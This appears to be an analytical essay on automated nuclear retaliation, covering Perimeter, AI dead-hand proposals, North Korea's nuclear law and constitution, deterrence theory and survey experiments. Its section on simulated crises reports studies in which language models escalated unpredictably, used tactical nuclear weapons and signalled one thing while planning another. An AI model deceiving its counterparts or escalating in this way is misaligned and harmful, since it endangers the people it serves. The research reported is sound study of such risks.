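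The signals are the hardest problem. Soviet planners expected decapitation to arrive as nuclear warheads on Moscow, and they built sensors for that. The attacks that small states have most reason to fear would look different:

- A conventional strike can kill the leader and cut every line to the forces without a nuclear explosion. Perimeter as the sources describe it would register silence and do nothing.
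- A very small nuclear warhead produces weaker signals. The explosion of stored ammonium nitrate in Beirut's port in 2020 had a force of several hundred tonnes of TNT or more and registered as a magnitude 3.3 earthquake, so seismic and pressure sensors set to notice a 0.3-kiloton warhead would also notice a bad industrial accident.
- A cyberattack can cut the link to the leadership while every leader is alive, or corrupt the sensor readings. It may leave no physical trace for the system to detect.

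Dropping the condition that a nuclear weapon has exploded, so that the system acts when the leadership goes silent during heavy bombing, would allow it to start a nuclear war rather than only retaliate in one. If Pakistan had had such a system when India struck its bases in May 2025, and a bomb or power failure had also cut the link to army headquarters in Rawalpindi, the conditions for nuclear use might have been met in a war that both governments were trying to limit. A small state must choose between a system that misses the most likely form of decapitation, a non-nuclear strike, and one that could fire during an ordinary war. Spending the same money on better communications and more hiding places looks better than either.

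A small state would also have less room for such a system. The Soviet Union could spread sensors across a continent and bury its bunkers far from any frontier. In a small country, one bunker may serve the whole force, and the officers who staff it commute in shifts. The software that helped Israel work out the addresses and routes of Khamenei's bodyguards could do the same for the bunker's crew.

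Perimeter would suit a state whose weapons are likely to survive a first strike but whose leaders are likely to die. Pakistan comes closest once its launchers have dispersed in a crisis, because it has many of them and its political and military leaders work in neighbouring cities. Britain is always in this position, with one hidden submarine and a vulnerable capital, but it relies on the prime minister's four letters to submarine commanders instead of a system like Perimeter. A ruler who chose Perimeter because he did not trust his officers would still have to trust the bunker crew and the technicians who maintain the sensors.

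### What AI would add

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed a more ambitious system than Perimeter, which needed only a short checklist. Their system would use AI, with responses chosen in advance, to detect an attack, decide and direct the forces faster than people could. In their *War on the Rocks* article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, they argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were shrinking the time a president would have to detect an attack, decide and respond, perhaps to less than those steps require. They judged other remedies, such as relying more on weapons that would survive an attack, inadequate or dangerous.

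Despite its title, Lowther and McGiffin's proposal differs from Perimeter. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, so it did not need to be fast. Their system was meant to respond before the incoming weapons landed, which makes it closer to automated launch on warning, without the safeguard of waiting for a detonation. The argument for speed is also weak for the United States, whose submarines at sea lose nothing by firing late. Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said that autumn that he was as strong a supporter of military AI as anyone, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused. A small state with no submarines might find the argument for speed more persuasive, unless its enemies are so close that even an instant decision would come too late.

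A true dead hand might use AI to estimate whether the government had been destroyed by weighing many weak signs, such as loss of contact, damage reports, intercepted messages and seismic readings. In principle, this could fill the gap left by sensors that respond only to nuclear explosions.

Software meant to recognise that a government has been destroyed would have no real examples to learn from. No country has suffered a nuclear attack on its command system, and when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, Japan had no network of sensors built to detect nuclear explosions. Engineers do have plenty of data on missile launches, from tests, space flights and recent wars, so they can train software to recognise a launch and measure its errors. To recognise the destruction of a government, they would have to train it on simulations. It would then be good at spotting the attacks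 its designers had imagined, but an enemy who wanted to avoid retaliation would look for one they had not, and the designers could not find out how often the software would miss a real attack.

Ryabikhin reports that the plan for the Soviet early-warning satellites at first included a visual channel, which would have let an operator look at the evidence alongside the automatic reading. The designers later removed it. They argued that highly qualified professionals had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and his judgement depended on his emotional state. The operator kept a separate line on which he could argue that a warning was mistaken, and in 1983 an officer correctly doubted a satellite warning. The designers' argument holds on most days, but when the algorithm meets something its programmers did not account for, the less-trained operator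 may have a better chance of being right, because he can ask whether the warning makes sense.

Leaving a person in the bunker to check the software might not restore that protection. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, and notes that AI systems often seem confident when they are wrong. Perimeter's crew had a few conditions that each officer could understand. A crew reading a single estimate, say a 97 per cent probability that the leadership is dead, would have nothing to check it against, because the telephone would be silent whether or not the estimate was right.

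AI would be safer if it could stop a launch but not start one. Kimball suggests that the major nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Such software could hold back Perimeter's rockets if the seismic readings looked like an earthquake. A state afraid of a disarming strike may well reject a firebreak, because a faulty or hacked one would stop a real retaliation.

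### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave when they make the decision. Most of this work uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. No government is known to have put such a model in charge of anything nuclear.

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five language models by having them play eight invented countries over a series of simulated days. The countries' possible actions ranged from negotiation through sanctions and invasion to a nuclear strike. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, even when there was no initial crisis. Nuclear strikes were rare and occurred most readily with a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training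 to make it safe and helpful. Some of its stated reasons were childish, such as that the country had the weapons and so should use them.

Two years later Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more demanding test, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models reasoned at length about their opponents' intentions and sometimes signalled one thing while planning another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but full-scale attacks on cities were much rarer. No model chose to give in, although that option was available. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but far more aggressive in games with a deadline.

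That last finding is the most relevant to launch decisions, which nearly always have a deadline. It is also a good reason to be careful with the others, because it shows how much the results depend on how a researcher sets up the game. A model told to act as a leader in a contest may play to win, and no one dies in the game. Models also learn from a great deal of fiction and strategic theory that centres on escalation. Newer models, which may behave differently, have since replaced all those Payne tested. The games also concern first use during a confrontation, whereas a dead hand would only have to detect whether an attack had already succeeded.

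Still, the experiments are evidence against the hope that a machine would be more predictable than a frightened person. Models with similar abilities behaved differently, and a single model changed its behaviour when the time limit changed. A government that could not predict how its system would act would have trouble explaining the system to an enemy it wanted to deter.

### Who has promised human control

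The United States, Britain and France made the first joint pledge in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The American nuclear posture review repeated the commitment that October. At the end of 2024 Congress wrote into law, as a statement of policy, that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. China joined the United States in a narrower statement by Xi and Biden in November 2024, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information that leads up to it.

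Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have made no comparable joint commitment. Among the small nuclear states, only Britain and France have pledged human control, and their submarines give them the least reason to want an automatic system.

Kimball sees a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch, but says governments have agreed no definitions, rules or means of holding each other to account. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome urging governments to avoid recklessly integrating AI into nuclear operations. Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal and preferably binding commitment, report regularly on how their forces use AI, and accept independent audits.

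A state could keep a loosely worded pledge of human control and still build Perimeter, because a leader switches the system on and an officer launches the rockets. Governments would have to define whether that counts as human control when the leader is dead by the time of the launch, the officer cannot consult anyone, and he is relying on a machine's signal that the conditions for firing are met.

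## Has North Korea already adopted automatic retaliation?

North Korea has a law that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. Since March 2026 its constitution has also allowed Kim Jong Un to delegate launch authority. Neither text shows that a machine would make the decision, and no outsider knows whether Kim has given anyone the orders that would put the law into effect.

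### The 2022 law

On 8 September 2022 the Supreme People's Assembly, North Korea's rubber-stamp parliament, passed a law on nuclear forces policy to replace a shorter one from April 2013. Article 3 of the new law covers command and has three clauses. Lee Sangkyu, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in Seoul, goes through them in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia Pacific Leadership Network (APLN).

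One clause gives command to Kim as head of the State Affairs Commission, the state's highest policy-making body. The forces obey his "monolithic command" and he has "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons, according to North Korean state media quoted in TASS's *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status*. The 2013 law had given the final say to the supreme commander of the army. Kim holds both posts, so the change did not alter who decides.

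Another clause creates a state nuclear forces command organisation to assist Kim. According to Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Kim appoints its members, who assist him from the decision to use nuclear weapons through to its execution.

The remaining clause, the famous one, applies if the command system is "placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces". In that case, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", according to the official English version quoted in Smith's (2022) Reuters report, *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) adds that the strike follows an "operation plan decided in advance". Lee's summary lists the targets, including the place the attack came from and the enemy's command centre.

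This seems to contradict Kim's monopoly on the decision, but under the advance plan he decides beforehand and others carry out his decision when the condition is met. Britain's letters of last resort can work in much the same way, as Eisenhower's orders to his bomber commander did, but both set stricter conditions. Under the published North Korean clause, a conventional attack that only endangers the command system would be enough to trigger an immediate strike. Secret orders may contain stricter rules.

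The clause also does not mention Kim's death. The law separately lists the circumstances in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons, including a "nuclear or nonnuclear attack" on the state leadership and the nuclear command organisation (Taipei Times, 2022). So an attack on the leadership permits a nuclear strike, while an attack that endangers the command system requires one. If an enemy killed Kim but left the command organisation working, the law would arguably permit a nuclear strike without requiring it.

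Some of the other circumstances have little to do with decapitation. Davenport quotes one about an attack on "important strategic objects" that North Korea judges to be "on the horizon", and another about "taking the initiative in war". These would allow Kim to strike first, even against a country without nuclear weapons. The 2013 law was narrower. According to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, it covered deterring and answering attacks by nuclear states, and in it North Korea promised not to threaten other countries unless they joined in such attacks.

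### What the constitution contains

The Assembly wrote the nuclear policy into the constitution in September 2023, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023), and revised the constitution again on 23 March 2026. For months the only available text of the revision was a copy that South Korea's Unification Ministry released in early May. Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (NK News, 2026) reports that North Korea's official website Naenara published the full text in November. The published text largely matches the May copy, according to London Business News' *Kim Jong-un takes direct command of North Korea’s nuclear arsenal*.

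The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) translates the May version of Article 89 of the constitution. Under it, the chairman of the State Affairs Commission commands all the armed forces, has command authority over the nuclear forces, and "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The corresponding article of the 2023 constitution covered the armed forces in general and did not single out nuclear weapons.

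The institute's full translation says that the chairman "may" delegate. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), by a US-based group of North Korea specialists, also uses "may" and describes delegation as an option open to Kim in a crisis. In one passage of its commentary, however, the institute writes that the chairman "should" delegate, which would come close to an instruction.

In May 2026 many news outlets reported that the constitution now ordered a nuclear strike if an enemy killed Kim, but the words they quoted came from the nuclear policy law. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* wrote of a constitutional "dead hand" but quoted Article 3 of that law, as did The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*. Both described the article as newly updated or revised, but their wording is almost identical to the official 2022 English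 version, so they were probably quoting the old law. Bulin's headline has the same mistake, though his article, which relays the Korea JoongAng Daily, sets out the two texts correctly.

The published constitution has not confirmed the May headlines. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026), a Newsweek article on the November version, lists four main changes. The one on nuclear weapons expands Kim's authority over them, with no mention of automatic launch.

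| Provision | 2013 law | 2022 law | 2026 constitution, Article 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on nuclear use | Kim, as supreme commander | Kim, as head of the State Affairs Commission | Kim, as head of the State Affairs Commission |
| Delegation | None reported | Not stated outright; a command organisation assists Kim | Kim may delegate to the command organisation |
| Attack endangers the command system | No automatic strike | Strike "automatically and immediately", under an advance plan | Not mentioned |
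| Attack on the leadership | Not a separate condition | One of the conditions that permit nuclear use | Not mentioned |

### Officers or a machine?

In the 2022 clause, "automatically" may describe a rule that people must follow rather than a machine. An American vice president becomes president automatically when the president dies, because the rule leaves nothing for anyone to decide. The clause could similarly require officers to carry out a plan once they conclude that the condition holds. That reading fits the rest of Article 3, which creates an organisation of people to carry out nuclear decisions, and Article 89, which names that organisation as the recipient of Kim's authority. A state that relied on a machine would have less need to provide for delegation.

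North Korea's forces also do not appear to be set up for automatic launch, since their warheads are in storage in peacetime. No outsider has reported the sensors or command rockets that a copy of Perimeter would need, but a closed country could easily hide the sensors and could call a command rocket an ordinary missile.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Reuters in 2022 that a technical system for automatic retaliation seemed unlikely for the moment. He expected organisational steps instead. For example, the first secretary of the ruling Workers' Party might confirm that Kim had died in a war, which would release the weapons under an order Kim gave while alive. This would be predelegation with a single condition, entrusted to a politician rather than a missile officer.

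Lee disagrees, calling it an "excessive interpretation" to find predelegation in the clause. He compares the clause to Perimeter, and expects North Korea to try to build a similar system in the long term if its technology allows. His commentary predates Article 89, which now explicitly provides for delegation. He also treats Perimeter as fully automatic, but its duty officers probably made the final decision to launch, so a North Korean copy could leave that decision to a person too.

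But the newer text does not fully refute Lee's reading. The 2022 clause applies when the command system itself is in danger, and the body that may receive Kim's authority under Article 89 is part of that system. If its members were in Pyongyang with him, one attack could kill them all. Delegation to the command organisation covers Kim's death but not the destruction of the organisation itself, which the 2022 clause seems to describe. To fire after that, North Korea would need either missile units that already had permission or a device that sent them an order, and neither text provides for these.

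Kim also could not count on having time to delegate during an attack, because missiles fired from near Seoul could reach Pyongyang within a few minutes. Article 89 would help against a surprise strike only if he had delegated authority beforehand, with conditions attached. The constitution does not specify whether he can delegate permanently, whether he can attach conditions, or how he would take the authority back.

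### The command system behind the texts

Outsiders know little about how North Korea would transmit a launch order. Myeongguk Cheon, in a study for the Nautilus Institute that predates the 2022 law, found no official statements about North Korean command and control beyond the legislation, and could not say whether the country had finished such a system or was even building one. Much of what others have written since is informed guesswork. Lee, for instance, suggests that the command organisation draws its members from the State Affairs Commission, the party leadership and senior commanders, and that a planning department under it prepares nuclear operations and sends units their codes. If he is right about the codes, a unit that lost contact with the capital might be unable to fire even if it had the authority to do so.

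North Korea has revealed somewhat more through its exercises. In March 2023 state media reported a drill simulating a nuclear counterattack, in which a short-range missile carried a dummy warhead that exploded 800 metres above the sea. Days later they said the drill had tested a combined system for managing nuclear weapons, which they called Haekbangasoe, or "nuclear trigger". In April 2024 crews of large rocket launchers fired a salvo in what state media described as these units' first exercise within that system. The crews practised switching to a nuclear posture after the government issues its highest alert, known as "Volcano".

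Although the name suggests a device that fires by itself, the drills, as state media described them, rehearsed the opposite of the 2022 clause, because the alert and the orders came from above and the units showed that they could respond. An exercise in automatic retaliation would have to begin with no word from Pyongyang, and state media have not described one. Kwon (2026), in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, reports that analysts use the same name for the system of delegated launch authority that Article 89 permits. This use of the name has probably helped spread the idea that the constitution contains a launch mechanism.

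The drills do show that individual North Korean units practise with nuclear orders. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, concludes that the country is highly proficient in command, in checking that orders are genuine, and in handling warheads in wartime. That is a generous conclusion, because the regime stages and reports the exercises itself. Han also estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 weapons and could make enough material for 7 to 18 more each year, which would make it harder for one man to control them all in a war.

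### A response to Iran, a bluff or a loosening of control?

Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea at Kookmin University in Seoul, called Iran "the wake-up call" in comments quoted by The News. He said North Korea watched American and Israeli attacks kill much of the Iranian leadership at once and responded by changing its constitution. He acknowledged that automatic retaliation may already have been policy before the change.

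Israel's killing of Khamenei cannot have prompted the automatic clause, which dates from September 2022, almost three and a half years earlier. It could have prompted the sentence on delegation, because the Assembly adopted the revised constitution a little over three weeks after his death, which left the drafters time to add it. But Kim had ordered a rewrite of the constitution by early 2024, and 38 North thinks the released text probably combines amendments from several sessions since 2021, so nobody outside North Korea can date that sentence. The killing may have persuaded Kim to publicise or strengthen a plan he already had.

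Other analysts see the texts mainly as messages. "Kim Jong-un does not need laws to launch a nuclear strike," Cheong Seong-chang of the Sejong Institute told reporters in 2022. He thought the law served to justify nuclear use in advance, at home and abroad. Davenport similarly doubts that a law passed by a largely symbolic legislature would stop Kim from changing the policy. By the same reasoning, the law would not compel him to delegate, and he could have written the automatic clause without giving any orders to implement it.

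That would make the clause a bluff, and an easy one to keep up, because nobody can check it until Kim is dead. A bluff would also suit a ruler who fears his officers, since none of them would get the power to fire. But Kim has to want the plan to work as well as to be believed, and the drills show that he is putting effort into the forces that would carry it out. Seo, in *북한의 새로운 핵태세 전환과 한국의 대응 전략*, a Korean-language study of the new posture, reads the 2022 law as a conditional delegation of nuclear control and judges the threat of a nuclear first strike on South Korea to be "more than a bluff". Seo bases this judgement on the North's short-range nuclear weapons and on a strategic culture that tends to overreact because of a sense of past victimhood. Because the judgement concerns a first strike, it is weaker evidence about whether officers would retaliate if Kim were killed.

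Analysts who see a real loosening of control disagree about when it happened. The Institute for the Study of War treats Article 89 as new and as North Korea's first mention of delegation. It argues that Kim may need to delegate because his missiles are increasingly mobile, and crews hiding in remote areas could lose contact when he wants them to retaliate. 38 North thinks it highly probable that nothing has changed in practice, and that the article publicises arrangements that, like similar ones for conventional forces, have existed for years. Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University quoted by Kwon, says the article appears designed for rapid and preemptive strikes as well as for a response when Kim cannot decide.

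38 North's view of the broad plan seems the most likely, because the 2022 clause makes little sense unless somebody can act without Kim. That doesn't mean officers hold launch authority today. The same constitution gives Kim a veto over laws and takes away the Assembly's power to remove him, and the delegation clause leaves every choice to him, including whom to appoint. The Institute for the Study of War's headline finding is a new "delegation model", but it says Kim's willingness to delegate in practice is unclear. Since he is so careful about rivals, he might well sign a delegation order but hold it back.

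### South Korea's plans to strike the leadership

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, and two of its plans rely on precise conventional strikes instead. Under Kill Chain, which it began to develop about a decade before the 2022 law, it would strike the North's missiles, and possibly its senior leaders, if a nuclear attack appeared imminent. Under Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, it would answer an attack by striking the North's leadership and main military facilities. Yoon Suk-yeol, who became president in 2022, gave Kill Chain new emphasis and put money into stealth fighters and submarine-launched missiles for it.

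The United States has made similar preparations. According to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, cited in Smith's Reuters report, the Trump administration reviewed and updated plans for a decapitation strike in 2017 while denying that it intended a limited attack on Kim. Davenport adds that American and South Korean forces have simulated such a strike in joint exercises. Both governments say they do not seek to change the North's government by force.

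Kim named Kill Chain in the speech that introduced the 2022 law. A Kill Chain strike is meant to prevent nuclear use, but it could meet the law's published condition for automatic retaliation. If South Korean intelligence saw the North loading warheads onto launchers and Seoul concluded that an attack was coming, it would strike the launchers and the headquarters that would give the order. The strike on the headquarters would place the command system "in danger", and the North Korean plan then calls for every surviving weapon assigned to it to be fired at once.

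South Korea could try to avoid triggering automatic retaliation by hitting only the launchers and sparing the command system, but Kim could then order the surviving launchers to fire. It could instead try to destroy both together, but that attack would have to be nearly perfect, which is difficult when even a small number of weapons are hidden. The attack would be easiest while the warheads were in storage, but Kill Chain is meant to be used once North Korea has begun removing them.

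Delegation itself could bring that moment closer. If South Korean intelligence learned during a crisis that Kim had passed launch authority to his officers, it might take this as preparation for an attack. Kim therefore has a reason to delegate early and secretly. But a secret delegation would leave Seoul unsure whether killing him would prevent a launch or cause one.

The punishment plan works differently, since Seoul would carry it out after a North Korean attack. Lee thinks the automatic clause is aimed mainly at this plan, because the plan targets the leaders. Under the clause, North Korea threatens further nuclear strikes if Seoul carries out the plan. Killing Kim would also remove the one person with clear authority to call off those strikes. The law gives him all the decisive powers over nuclear weapons, and neither its published clauses nor Article 89 specifies who could order the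 crews to stop after his death.

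## How much do these postures add to deterrence?

Kim's threat of an automatic strike is useful to him only if his enemies believe it before they attack, because firing back afterwards cannot restore what he has lost. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about strategic threats in general in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He wrote that carrying out such a threat is usually painful for both sides, and that its purpose is to deter an act beforehand, not to avenge it afterwards.

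### Threats that bind the person who makes them

An enemy has reason to doubt a country's threat if carrying it out would hurt that country. Schelling's answer is for the country to commit itself, either by showing that it would have to act or by arranging matters so that it would clearly want to. His example is the American troops in Europe, who were there to convince Soviet leaders that a war in Europe would involve the United States whether or not it wanted to be.

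Automated retaliation is a commitment of this kind. Schwartz and Horowitz compare it to throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly does this, the other has to swerve because the first no longer can. Similarly, the ruinous consequences of a nuclear strike will not stop a computer from launching one unless somebody has programmed it to take them into account.

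Schelling also described a weaker kind of threat, "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener warns that war may follow but can't be sure whether it will. The uncertainty must come from something he doesn't control, such as a false alarm or an officer's panic. A Soviet leader who started a crisis knew that both sides would put their forces on alert, and that alerts made a mistake more likely. Schelling saw an advantage in threatening a risk instead of a certainty. If a state threatens certain war and the enemy doesn't stop, it must either fight or lose its credibility. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war, it can carry out the threat and still have a 95% chance of avoiding war.

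Predelegation to crews near a front, such as those of Pakistan's Nasr missiles, deters partly through shared risk. An Indian general cannot know what a crew will do when his tanks come close, and Pakistani generals may not know either. Schelling wanted the shared risk to be one that only the enemy's withdrawal could end, and India can end the risk from the Nasr by halting its tanks. However, a disarming strike that destroys the weapons also removes the danger that somebody will fire them by mistake. A state that keeps armed missiles under loose control in peacetime therefore gives its rival one more reason to try to destroy them.

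In 1960, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, imagined an extreme case of firm commitment. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine reprint from his book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes a buried bomb that could destroy all human life, connected to a computer that would set it off if sensors registered, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Coding errors aside, Kahn thought the machine would seem the ideal deterrent against a direct attack.

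Kahn still rejected the machine. Deterrence might fail, and the machine would then kill too many people with no chance for anyone to intervene. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own, and many people would find the device more provoking than anything short of an attack. Kahn thought most leaders would rather give way to an enemy or run a large risk of surprise attack than buy one.

According to a paper from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. An automated system in a small nuclear state would be cheap compared with a fleet of submarines, and the enemy could not easily use persuasion to stop it from firing. It would be much less controllable than a leader. It would also lack the strongest feature of Kahn's doomsday machine, a bomb that could not be destroyed, because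 it could fire only the weapons the attacker had missed.

### Does a small state lack the will or the means?

Schelling's and Kahn's devices mostly addressed doubts about a state's will to carry out its threats. In a 1960 article, Kahn discussed a future Berlin crisis in which American negotiators could not spell out a believable threat, although the United States had plenty of weapons. He concluded that threats of mutual homicide are not a credible way to control an aggressor, except to deter an attack on one's own country.

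Commitment theory adds little when a small nuclear state fears a disarming strike. If a nuclear strike has killed hundreds of thousands of its people, few would doubt that the survivors want to hit back. They are more likely to lack a launcher, or anyone who can give a valid order, than the will to retaliate. Predelegation and automation can supply the order.

The leader's will to retaliate is in real doubt if the strike spares his cities. An attacker might use accurate conventional missiles to destroy 48 of a state's 50 weapons while killing few civilians. The leader could still fire the other two, but the attacker could then destroy his cities. He might well decide not to fire, and an attacker who expects that will be less afraid to strike. Better accuracy makes this kind of attack more plausible, and a binding commitment to retaliate could help deter it. But the commitment would have to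 cover conventional attacks. A system that requires nuclear explosions before it retaliates, as Perimeter did, would still leave the leader free not to fire.

### A simple model of the threat

Let r be the chance that a valid order reaches the surviving crews and they act on it. Let s be the chance that at least one weapon survives the attack and gets past any missile defence. If r and s are independent, the chance of retaliation is r times s. For a state with 50 weapons in separate places and an enemy without missile defence, s is 0.92 if the attacker has a 0.95 chance of destroying each weapon, and 0.395 if that chance is 0.99.

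Predelegation and automation raise only r, so they add less as the attacker's counterforce improves.

Launch on warning raises s, because the missiles leave before the attack lands, and r, because the leader gives the order while still alive. Let w be the probability that the sensors detect the attack and the missiles get away in time, and assume that at least one missile then reaches its target. If the warning fails, the chance of retaliation is rs, the same as without launch on warning. The overall chance of retaliation is therefore w + (1 − w)rs, with r at 0.3, the value assumed for a state with no special posture. The table compares the postures one at a time for the 50-weapon state.

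| Posture | Attacker destroys each weapon with probability 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0.3) | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Predelegation (r = 0.7) | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Automated retaliation (r = 0.9) | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Launch on warning that works half the time | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Launch on warning that works one time in ten | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The values of r and w are illustrative guesses, and no government could measure its own, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. To do better than automated retaliation, launch on warning has to work about 77 per cent of the time in the first column, 27 per cent in the second and only 6 per cent in the third. So as AI improves an attacker's ability to find weapons, a worried government will find launch on warning increasingly attractive compared with the other two postures. That holds only where the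 missiles' flight time leaves a chance of launching before they land. For Pakistan against India, or North Korea against an attack from the South, w is close to zero and the first row applies.

Treating r and s as independent probably makes the small state look slightly weaker than it is. If the attacker's intelligence missed the launchers, it would probably miss some command bunkers too, so the weapons and the means of ordering their launch would tend to survive together. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about r.

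A higher chance of retaliation deters only if it changes the attacker's decision. Suppose an attacker will strike if the chance of retaliation is below one in five. In the first column, the small state deters this attacker without either posture. In the second, both predelegation and automation raise the chance from below one in five to above it. In the third, neither comes close to deterring the attacker. If the attacker would accept even odds of retaliation, either posture would deter it in the first column, but neither would in the second. Predelegation and automation therefore help only in intermediate cases, where retaliation is too unlikely to deter without them but likely enough with them. A government cannot know whether it is in such a case without knowing how much risk its enemy will take.

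Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. If he is right, states are most tempted to automate when s is low, which is also when automation adds least to the chance of retaliation.

The model also has to account for the attacker's fear of being struck first. In a crisis, a stronger state may think there is a probability p that the small one will fire first, on purpose or by mistake. It runs that risk if it waits, and if it strikes, it risks retaliation with probability rs. If the two disasters are equally bad, waiting is better only while rs is greater than p. In the second column, a state with no special posture has an rs of 0.12, which deters an enemy who puts p at 0.10. Predelegation raises rs to 0.28, but if the enemy sees officers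 with launch authority and raises its estimate of p to 0.30, striking becomes less risky than waiting.

### Testing automated threats on the British

Nobody has observed how a government reacts to an automated nuclear threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments, which they report in a 2025 preprint and a peer-reviewed article, *Delegating Destruction* (2026). All three use the same scenario. In 2030, some years after the war in Ukraine ends, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

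In the first survey, run in September 2023, 800 British citizens read about an ambiguous Russian warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read one of two versions of the explicit threat. In one, Putin would make the final decision himself; in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and those given the automated version also read that the system was switched on. The respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should cross it.

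Making the threat explicit had a large effect, whether or not retaliation was automated. After the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent of respondents thought Russia was more likely than not to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, 56 per cent did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation also raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use, which was 12.3 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would. Twenty per cent strongly opposed crossing the line when a computer would decide, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would.

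The second survey, of about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, was a harder test. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences that said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. They were also less willing to cross the line, but that difference was not statistically significant.

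The third survey, in October 2024, asked 117 British MPs, who are much closer to the people who would decide. Each MP read both versions, in random order. They gave nearly the same chance of nuclear use in both, 38.5 per cent when Putin would decide and 39.1 per cent when a machine would. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

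| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Willingness to cross Russia's line | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

The result for MPs is odd because, in theory, people back down when they find a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can reason with a computer, and so been more cautious. Or they may have thought they could justify backing down to voters more easily by pointing to something as unprecedented as an automated threat. In the first survey too, perceived credibility explained only a little over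 a quarter of the effect on people's willingness to cross the line. People seem to have feared the automated threat in ways that their probability estimates do not capture.

In a later article for a general audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes of 9 to 13 points meaningful but modest, and far from a cure-all for a state that wants to coerce others. The sample of MPs was also small.

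### What the Estonian scenario can't tell a small state

The surveys concern a great power that threatens nuclear war to keep land it has just seized. Scholars who doubt the value of nuclear threats think the threats fail in such cases. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir at Kargil, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the loss, but India fought back. Sceptics cite the Kargil war as a failed attempt at nuclear blackmail by a small nuclear state.

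A small state's threat to retaliate for a disarming strike is much easier to believe, because the state would be answering an attack on itself. If automation can strengthen an implausible threat, as the British results suggest, it should also strengthen this one. But automation has less room to strengthen a threat that people already believe, and the 12-point rise started from one that many respondents thought was a bluff.

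Russia also has plenty of weapons that would survive and reach their targets. Readers of the scenario had no reason to doubt that the missile would get through, so the experiments test only whether people think the order will be given. In the model's terms, s was close to 1 throughout. For North Korea or Pakistan, an enemy's estimate of s may determine whether deterrence holds, and the surveys provide no evidence about that.

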